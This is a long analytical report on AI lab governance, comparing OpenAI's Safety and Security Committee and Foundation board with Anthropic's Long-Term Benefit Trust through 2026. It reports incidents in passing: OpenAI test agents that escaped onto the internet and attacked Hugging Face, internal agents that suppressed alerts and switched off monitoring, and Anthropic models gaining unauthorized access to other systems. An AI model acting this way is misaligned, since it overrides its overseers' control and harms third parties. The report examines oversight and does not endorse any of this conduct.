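OpenAI's main rules are in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company judges whether a model is safe enough. The coalition Not For Private Gain found in early September that OpenAI hadn't updated the document since April 2025. An employee reading it wouldn't have learned that the SSC belongs to the Foundation or can require safety measures. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws in California and Europe. According to the coalition, the new framework is weaker and largely covers models released to outsiders, although the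 older one still applies to models used inside the company.

The committee faced a harder decision over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September. OpenAI had designated the model as having critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The company was supposed to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI designated Astra first. In the meantime, OpenAI announced safeguards for Astra, including isolated testing environments and extra monitoring.

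The SSC has the final say on releases such as Astra, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article relaying a TechCrunch report. If so, the committee either approved the model or chose not to stop it. That may have been the right decision, but it would have been easier to make and defend if OpenAI had written the standard before it had a model waiting for release.

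### Who works for the committee?

All SSC members are part-time. Kolter runs a university department, D'Angelo runs a company, Nakasone founded an institute at Vanderbilt University, and Christiano advises the government. They can't read every test log, so the people who summarize the logs have a lot of influence over what the members see.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to helping its directors oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. It has since announced a chief financial officer, a director of operations and heads for several grant programs. None of these jobs involves checking OpenAI's models, although one of the program heads, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, would be well qualified to do it.

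There is no public sign that this has changed since September, but the SSC could have unannounced staff, or it could borrow employees from OpenAI Group under the 2025 agreement. Borrowed employees would know the systems well, but they would be investigating their own managers and might later have to work for them again.

The Foundation could easily afford its own investigators. Ten investigators at $240,000 a year each would cost $2.4 million, or about a quarter of 1% of the $1 billion in grants it planned for the year.

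The OpenAI Foundation has been looking for an executive director since March. It still had none in September, and none of the six latest announcements on its home page at the start of October named one. It doesn't appear to have filled the post since. Not For Private Gain argues that the vacancy probably weakens oversight. That is true only if the job includes oversight, and Inside Philanthropy describes it as running the philanthropy, where work such as Alzheimer's grants would leave a director little time for safety tests.

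Taylor's testimony in Musk v. Altman suggests that he saw the Foundation mainly as a grantmaker. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it didn't. He called OpenAI Group "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

Taylor was answering a question about research staff, and a charity can oversee safety without doing research, so his answer doesn't prove that he ignores the Foundation's other duties. But he chairs both boards, and when he said that the company "ensures safety," he left out the committee that is supposed to check whether it does. By September, in the announcement of Christiano's appointment, he was saying that Christiano would strengthen "the Board's oversight" and the SSC's work. The board has described its role better in public since May, but its visible staffing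 has not improved.

The committee also depends on safety specialists inside OpenAI, and some of them have left. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years, including its Preparedness team, which it dissolved shortly before the Hugging Face attack. A company can continue this work elsewhere, but each reorganization can make it harder for a director to know whom to ask about it.

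In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The three then published a letter to the board, the SSC and two other bodies, asking OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety. They warned that the dismissals could discourage colleagues from speaking up. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

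An outsider can't tell from the two accounts whether the dismissals were fair. The SSC could investigate, and it has reason to, because it needs staff to trust that they can bring it bad news. But OpenAI's research leaders gave the public reply to a letter addressed to the board. Even if the directors also looked into the matter privately, that reply may have given employees the impression that managers handle letters sent to the board.

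### What did the committee know in July?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Staff had noticed agents from separate tests communicating with each other as early as May, but hadn't understood what it meant. After the attack, OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own agents were responsible.

Managers couldn't have told the committee about the attack before they knew about it, so the committee's responsibility depends on what it heard about the earlier warning signs. If managers reported them and the committee let the tests continue, it made a serious mistake. If managers recognized the danger and kept quiet, they undermined the board much as Helen Toner said Altman had in 2023.

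A third explanation seems more likely. The employees who saw the signs didn't think what they saw justified stopping the test, so they probably saw no reason to tell a committee of the Foundation's board. In that case, the information could have failed to reach the committee without anyone concealing it. The earlier board had a similar problem with the launch of ChatGPT. The SSC could require staff to report every case of an agent gaining unauthorized access, even if they consider it unimportant.

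Not For Private Gain couldn't establish whether the committee knew about the earlier failures. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by early September, and OpenAI didn't respond when TechCrunch asked for his view. He may have had good legal reasons for his silence, because California had begun to investigate. OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee the company's own investigation of the attack. This is part of the committee's job, but it may have to examine its own failure to ask questions.

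The California Department of Justice accuses OpenAI of withholding detailed information about the full set of its loss-of-control incidents and of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI itself counted more than 80 such incidents. The company says it has worked constructively with the attorney general's office. If the state is right, OpenAI is reluctant either to collect this information or to share it, and its directors would need to find out which.

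Managers who are trying to be honest may also give directors incomplete reports. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press's account of California's lawsuit. Directors can learn very little from a report that the monitors found no problems if the agents could turn the monitors off.

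The state named both the Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants, but in the introduction to its complaint it treats them as a single "OpenAI" and doesn't separate their decisions. If the case goes ahead, the state could seek the SSC's minutes and its correspondence with managers. Those would be much better evidence of the committee's role than anything OpenAI has published.

### Who decided to pause?

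OpenAI slowed or stopped work on its most capable models several times after the attack. In August it paused some training and testing as Astra approached the critical level for cyber capabilities, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

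The published accounts don't establish whether the SSC ordered these steps, approved them or heard about them afterwards. A board that ordered them against managers' wishes would be very strong. But The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that in an essay on 30 November 2026, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI presented the September pause as a company decision that put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Managers probably proposed at least some of the pauses, because they follow training every day and directors don't.

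The committee could still have influenced them, since executives might pause a training run because they expect the SSC to demand it the following week. Christiano joined the same month as the September pause, but that is weak evidence that he caused it, because new incidents also gave managers reasons to stop.

If managers did make the decision, it reflects well on them but doesn't show whether the board could have forced them to make it. The two delays Kolter described are more useful evidence, even though they were probably smaller, because in those cases the committee asked for something managers hadn't already done.

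OpenAI argued in the same essay that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass each capability threshold. It wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. The SSC could probably impose a version of this rule on OpenAI without waiting for competitors, because its remit includes model development. The SSC would have to accept the commercial cost, and its members would have to consider only the mission when deciding whether to impose the rule.

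The directors might disagree about whether to delay a release. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI has suggested in the past that releasing AI broadly helps make it safe by giving society a chance to adapt. A director who accepts that argument could cite safety as a reason to vote against a delay. Kolter and Christiano have enough technical knowledge to challenge the argument, but it is partly about society, so the committee needs more than technical knowledge to judge it.

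### Outside assessors

On 16 November 2026, the day California sued, OpenAI announced a program that could give the SSC a second source of information. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations that would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company.

Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

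A part-time director can't do these kinds of checks alone. The assessors can see material such as source code, unfinished models and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers. They plan to publish reports, so some of their findings should reach the SSC even if managers would prefer to summarize them.

But the access depends on what each evaluation needs. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Unlike an employee, an assessor with a defined task may need permission to follow an unexpected clue into another team's work. The SSC could make the program more valuable by choosing some of the tasks itself and receiving the reports before managers do.

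### One year of the 2025 agreements

About ten months after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's compliance with the terms set by the two attorneys general. Several of its ratings concerned whether the board could do its job.

| Commitment | Not For Private Gain's rating, early September 2026 | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| The SSC can require safety measures and halt releases | Compliant | None known |
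| A second nonprofit-only director within a year | To be determined | Met by Christiano's appointment |
| OpenAI Group's directors consider only the mission in safety decisions | Potentially noncompliant | California sued over the July attack, but on other legal grounds |
| OpenAI Group gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No announcement of staff for oversight |
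| Most of OpenAI Group's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Christiano joined only as an observer, so the voting members didn't change |
| Independent audit, pay and nominations committees | Uncertain | None known |
| A public report on the mission at least once a year | To be determined | No sign of a report by early December |

The coalition's members had campaigned on the restructuring, but in its review the coalition also called Kolter's testimony encouraging and gave OpenAI credit for several commitments. Its criticism that OpenAI had only one nonprofit-only director is now out of date, because the review predates Christiano's appointment.

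A bigger limit is that the coalition had to rely on public information. It rated many commitments "presumed compliant" because it saw no evidence of a breach, and others "potentially noncompliant" because it saw reasons for suspicion. Neither rating shows what happened in board meetings. The attorneys general should be able to judge better because they can meet the directors and demand documents, but they haven't published a comparable review.

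*OpenAI Report Card* is less cautious. Its writers told California's attorney general in May that the board structure lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight", and they concluded in October that a year of OpenAI's behavior had proved them right. Bad outcomes count against the board, but they don't show that the overlap was the cause, since Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents with different boards.

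OpenAI could answer much of this criticism in the annual mission report it agreed to publish. It completed the restructuring in late October 2025, so one would expect the first report around the end of October 2026. It doesn't appear to have published one by early December. OpenAI might argue that it can report on a full year only after the year ends, which would excuse a delay of several weeks but not a much longer one.

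Not For Private Gain suggests that OpenAI use the report to explain how the SSC learned about safety incidents, what it did in response and how many people work for it. OpenAI would also disclose whether the Foundation has its own lawyers and whether the SSC reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. These are reasonable requests, and OpenAI could meet most of them without exposing trade secrets or helping anyone attack its systems.

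### What would a stock listing change?

OpenAI aims to list its shares in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Its operating loss reached $10.9 billion in the three months to September 2026, more than its revenue. A company losing that much needs investors' confidence. OpenAI appointed two bank executives a month after filing its draft registration statement, which makes sense as preparation for seeking that confidence.

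A listing wouldn't automatically weaken the Foundation's legal control, which rests on its special voting stock and its approval rights. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that these rights, and the SSC's separate contract with the company, will survive a listing. The Foundation's directors could agree to give some of them up, but they would have to warn California first.

The pressure on the SSC would increase. If it delayed an important model, the share price could fall within minutes, reducing the value of employees' stock. The committee's members would then have to defend the delay, though they might never be able to show that it had prevented an accident.

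On the other hand, a listing would make it easier for the Foundation to sell some of its shares. The Foundation could use the money to pay its own lawyers and investigators for decades, without relying on OpenAI Group to provide them.

Outsiders would also learn more about the board. Listed companies in the US have to say which directors they consider independent and disclose significant deals with companies in which directors or executives have an interest. Those disclosures should clarify the arrangements with Cerebras and Helion. Listed companies also normally have to file their most important contracts, which might include the unpublished agreement that defines what the SSC can approve.

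## How does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust compare?

OpenAI is still preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The buyers got little say over the company because the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the seven founders have a majority of the votes on most other matters.

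The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, so they are more independent of the company than most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors are of OpenAI Group. They also have less power to intervene. They can replace the people who supervise the chief executive, but their published powers don't include halting the release of a model.

### How the trust works

Anthropic wrote an earlier version of the trust, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into its investment documents in 2021 and announced the current version in 2023. The trust has the same purpose as the company. According to the announcement, the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances stockholders' financial interests with its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects.

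The trust's terms give trustees a weaker instruction than the one OpenAI accepted for safety decisions, in which OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission. A trustee who gave no weight to stockholders' financial interests, even when deciding about a dangerous model, would arguably be breaking the trust's terms.

Anthropic intends the trust to have five voting trustees. A Delaware trust institution serves as an additional "administrative trustee", with a few narrow powers that keep the trust under Delaware law. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees serve one-year terms and have since chosen their own successors in consultation with the company.

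The trust's power comes from a single Class T share. If the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they would probably start with persuasion, since they also advise the board and the company's leaders. If that failed, they could remove some of the four directors they had elected and replace them with people who shared their concern. The trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, themselves, but the new board could dismiss him or delay the release.

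This would take longer than an order from OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and the trustees would need suitable replacements who could start immediately.

Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and leave day-to-day decisions and ordinary commercial strategy alone. They might, for example, make sure that the company's leaders had reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. But a hasty release can look like a day-to-day decision until something goes wrong.

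### Who votes on what

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026 and amended it in November. Under the prospectus, the company has five classes of stock, which NDTV Profit and Financial Express describe in detail.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on the company's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders personally | One per share, but only 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
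| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the seven founders control | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose | No |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority directs its share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders who agree can therefore decide any ordinary stockholder vote.

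This voting structure protects the company from investors who want faster growth or a sale. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, relaying a CNBC report, Anthropic warned that the structure could make an unwanted merger harder and would limit other investors' influence.

But the founders are investors too. Their listed Class A holdings, which include some stock options, come to about 1.7 billion shares, worth roughly $141 billion at the offer price of $83. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. If all seven founders gave that much, they would keep about $28 billion between them. They may well put safety first, but they have a financial reason not to.

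### The board's safety committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to a Reuters report on the prospectus, carried by KSL, its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official under Donald Trump. Novartis has to test potentially dangerous products before selling them, so Narasimhan has useful experience for reading safety results. But government regulators also check Novartis's drugs, as they do Novo Nordisk's.

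This committee's membership is clearer than its powers. Unlike the SSC, it belongs to the company's own board, so even if it has similar powers, the full board may be able to take them away. The trustees could prevent that only by electing directors who valued the committee.

Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent nominations committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to appoint Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president, chairs its board and is the chief executive's sister, to that committee. The trustees still make their own choices for four seats, but because they work part-time, they might welcome a shortlist of candidates from the company.

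### What the trustees receive

The LTBT's trustees aren't volunteers. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported in August that they receive "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year" and no shares. The figure comes from one unnamed person, so it needs some caution. If it is right, even $200,000 would be well above the $143,702 that OpenAI's best-paid outside director received in 2024.

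The trustees' pay almost certainly comes from Anthropic, because the trust's only known asset is a share with no economic rights. Neither their exact pay nor their hours are public. The trust isn't a charity and doesn't file a Form 990, so outsiders can't estimate hourly pay even roughly, as they can from the five hours a week reported for OpenAI's board. At five hours a week, $200,000 a year would be about $770 an hour.

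The other trustees, not Anthropic's managers, decide each year whether a trustee stays and keeps receiving the fee. But they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments. If that requirement covers reappointments, a trustee who had blocked a profitable release could face criticism from the chief executive within months.

### Access to information

The trustees can ask Anthropic for information and for any resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, which might include an analyst or an outside expert. It is not publicly known whether they have requested such resources, or whether they have their own staff or budget.

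Morley and colleagues, who drafted the arrangement for Anthropic, explained that the company can refuse a request that would involve "clearly unreasonable expense or effort" compared with the benefit to the trust. This is a sensible limit on pointless requests, but it lets managers judge first whether an investigation of their own work is worth the expense or effort. At OpenAI, the Foundation's board makes the final decision in a dispute over resources.

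Weinberg and Pau's source also said that trustees often attend Anthropic's board meetings. Trustees who attend can hear the directors' questions instead of relying on a summary, though managers still prepare most of what a board discusses.

The Class T share also entitles the trust to advance notice of certain major decisions. In the version of Anthropic's charter that a critic examined in 2024, the company had to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before it sold or transferred stock with at least half of the total votes. That is very little time for part-time trustees to find a lawyer, understand the deal and agree on a response, especially if it includes a weekend. The OpenAI Foundation must give California 21 days' notice of a change of control.

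It would be useful to know how the trustees responded in 2026 when Anthropic decided to create a share with 50.1% of the votes for its founders. They may have supported it as protection against outside investors. If they objected and Anthropic went ahead, that would be the best available evidence of how much influence they have.

### Trustees come and go

The first five trustees were Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND research institute; Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who ran global health organizations; Zach Robinson, who ran the charity Effective Ventures US; and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. Months later, the trust still hadn't replaced either of them.

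By July 2026, Shah was the only one of the first five trustees still serving. He chaired the trust, and the other members were Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. That month they appointed Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, whom Anthropic (2026) described as independent of its management and investors.

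Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, leaving the trust with three members. In October, Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic had added Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust. If nobody else has joined or left since then, the trust has four members and one vacancy.

The rule against trustees holding equity is supposed to keep them indifferent to Anthropic's share price, but Cuéllar's new job exposes a gap in it. A trustee who hopes to become an executive has a reason to please the people who would hire him, and his future pay would probably include stock. There is no evidence that Cuéllar was too lenient as a trustee. Even so, a two-year wait before trustees could work for Anthropic would remove most of the problem with few drawbacks.

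Vacancies also matter because so few people hold this power. If the trustees decide by majority vote, two of the three who remained in August could have replaced most of Anthropic's board. But if one of the three had been ill and the other two had disagreed, the trust could not have acted.

### When did the trust get its majority?

In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. Its charter set a deadline of 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reported in mid-2024 that Anthropic had raised $7 billion in the previous year alone. The trust therefore probably gained the right to elect a majority by early 2025, unless the board was slow to make that determination.

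The date when the trust's appointees became a majority is less certain, because outsiders have struggled to work out which directors hold the trust's seats. Jay Kreps, a software executive, joined the board in 2024, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025, and Liddell and Narasimhan in 2026. Kreps's departure in May 2026 left six directors, and the trust may have elected only three of them.

NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust* confirms that the trustees had the power to appoint a majority of the board by July 2026. At the time of the listing they were entitled to four of the seven seats, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But the blogger thezvi describes one of these seats as "trickier" than the others in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus.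 If the trustees have less freedom to fill that seat, they fully control only three, one short of a majority.

The trust is not known to have removed a director or overruled Anthropic's managers. It may have influenced them privately, which would be hard to detect from outside. By contrast, the chair of OpenAI's SSC has testified under oath that the committee made two formal requests for delay.

### Is the trust powerless?

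The best-known criticism of the trust concerns how it can be changed. Morley and colleagues listed three ways. The trustees and stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can make a change without the trustees' consent.

AI Lab Watch, a website that follows the safety practices of AI developers, raised concerns about that last power in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. It criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details or showing that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

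Morley and colleagues defended the supermajority rule as a "failsafe" against the trustees. They said the required majority would grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful. Anthropic added it was rare to get something like this right on the first try. These are good reasons to allow some changes. The trustees choose their own successors, and the Hershey Trust's history shows how badly such a group can behave.

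But the rule lets the people with the most money at stake correct the trustees. If directors installed by the trustees delayed a model for six months, stockholders who lost money would have a reason to weaken the trust, and the value of their shares could depend on how quickly they did it.

A second post from the same site, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, was somewhat more reassuring. It examined the company's charter, obtained from Delaware in 2024, and found that amending the trust's powers also required the votes of at least 75% of the directors. On a board of seven that means six, so two directors could block a change. If the trust had chosen four dependable directors, it would have been fairly safe from such an amendment.

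The author was still concerned about the Trust Agreement, a separate document Anthropic hadn't published. It lets the company and some long-standing stockholders enforce the trust's terms, which might have given them another way to control the trustees. An independent source told the author that this was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, but the author hadn't verified it. Companies usually adopt a new charter when they go public, so the thresholds from 2024 may no longer apply.

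### What changed with the listing

According to the prospectus, Amazon and Google each own stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but they receive Class N shares, which normally have no vote. They therefore have little voting power to organize a shareholder revolt, and ordinary investors can't outvote the founders.

The founders are a bigger threat to the trust. According to thezvi, they can overrule it if the employees side with them. Employees vote through Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. Although this seems to give the least selfish employees more influence, they still have a reason to want a high share price. If an employee has pledged shares to a malaria charity, a higher price would buy more bed nets, and a delay that cut the price would hurt the charity.

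This is a serious weakness because the trust exists partly to check Anthropic's managers, and the founders include the chief executive and the president. If Anthropic's employees and the other founders sided with Dario Amodei, as OpenAI's employees did with Sam Altman in 2023, they could apparently defeat the trust by voting, without having to threaten to resign.

The trust still has some power. Founders who disagree among themselves, or can't persuade enough employees, would have to accept its choice of directors. Overruling it would also be very public and would damage the company's reputation for putting safety first. The trust is probably least able to stop a mistake that the founders all support.

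The trust's power should grow as founders leave. Once most of them have gone, the Class F and Class E shares will disappear together, and thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The board will also split at that point into three groups with three-year terms, one group elected each year. This would slow a hostile buyer, but it could also slow the trust unless the trustees can still remove their directors at any time.

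### The trust and the OpenAI Foundation

| | Anthropic's LTBT | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Reportedly hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, almost certainly from Anthropic | Up to about $140,000 for outside directors in 2024, from OpenAI's businesses |
| Financial interest | Trustees hold no equity, and the trust's share has no economic rights | The Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group in October 2025, and some directors own shares in its suppliers |
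| Overlap with the company's board | No known overlap, though trustees often attend board meetings | Nine of eleven directors vote on both boards |
| Power over releases | Indirect, through the directors it elects | Direct, through the SSC |
| Power over the company's directors | Elects and removes four of seven | Appoints all of them and can remove them |
| Outside enforcement | Anthropic itself and some long-standing stockholders | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |

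The gap in pay probably matters little, because both groups are paid far more than most charity directors and neither depends on the chief executive alone for reappointment.

OpenAI's arrangement is better on paper for obtaining information, because the SSC reviews every model before release and managers know they will have to bring it the test results. Anthropic's trustees can ask for the same results, but they first have to know that a decision is coming and deserves their attention. They could fix much of this by making a standing request to receive every pre-release safety report and to be told of every case in which a model gained unauthorized access to another system. Anthropic's models have gained such access, and it isn't clear when the trustees found out.

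Overlapping boards also help keep the Foundation informed, because a director who sits on both receives OpenAI Group's board papers automatically and can question its executives at any meeting.

Anthropic's trustees are in a better position to judge impartially because they have no shares to protect and don't have to criticize their own decisions. Hansmann and Thomsen found that Danish companies did better financially when their foundations kept some distance. This gives modest support to the trust's design, although the researchers didn't measure safety.

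The trustees have less technical expertise, however. Christiano was the only AI safety researcher among the first five, and he now sits on OpenAI's SSC. The later publicly named trustees have specialized in national security, law, economics and astrophysics. thezvi concluded that the trust still looked like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

That criticism is fair, but a safety committee also needs people who can recognize a weak explanation. Bernanke has relevant experience because the Federal Reserve supervises banks whose managers know more about their own risks than it does. Stubbs should be comfortable with difficult technical evidence. The best arrangement would combine Anthropic's financial independence with one or two trustees who could find what the company had missed in the raw results of a safety test.

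### Could the trust stop a release?

The trust looks weakest at acting on its judgments. The SSC can tell OpenAI Group to wait, while the LTBT would have to persuade directors or replace them, possibly while the founders were trying to win over the staff. The LTBT would need weeks of warning to do this well, but a developer might decide on a release in days.

After OpenAI's crisis in 2023, TIME reported, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't. His answer was too confident. Anthropic's directors have to weigh stockholders' interests, which should make them more careful about destabilizing the company, but four of them could still vote to dismiss Amodei, and the employees could still threaten to leave with him.

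Anthropic's spending obligations would also make a long pause difficult. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of that is due within a year. Its cloud contracts are mostly non-cancellable, and some require payment "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus. Anthropic would therefore still have to make payments if the trust's directors halted its newest models.

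Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing brought in more. It could pay the next year's commitments almost twice over with no revenue, though it would also have wages and other costs to cover. It should be able to afford a three-month pause, but probably not a two-year one. A director who understood these contracts might hesitate to start a pause with no clear end.

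Anthropic has less of the outside enforcement that could make up for some of this weakness. The LTBT isn't a charity, so no attorney general is responsible for protecting its purpose. The company and the stockholders who can enforce its terms may want the trust to interfere less.

The listing made it easier for stockholders to sue directors for neglecting the mission. Before, they needed a 2% stake, which would have been worth about $22 billion at the offer price. Now they need only $2 million worth of shares, or roughly 24,000 shares at that price. A wealthy critic or a small foundation could buy that many, though winning the suit would still be difficult.

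California could also sue Anthropic over a dangerous test, as it sued OpenAI in November. But the state's attorney general has no known agreement to meet regularly with Anthropic's trustees, as he has with members of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
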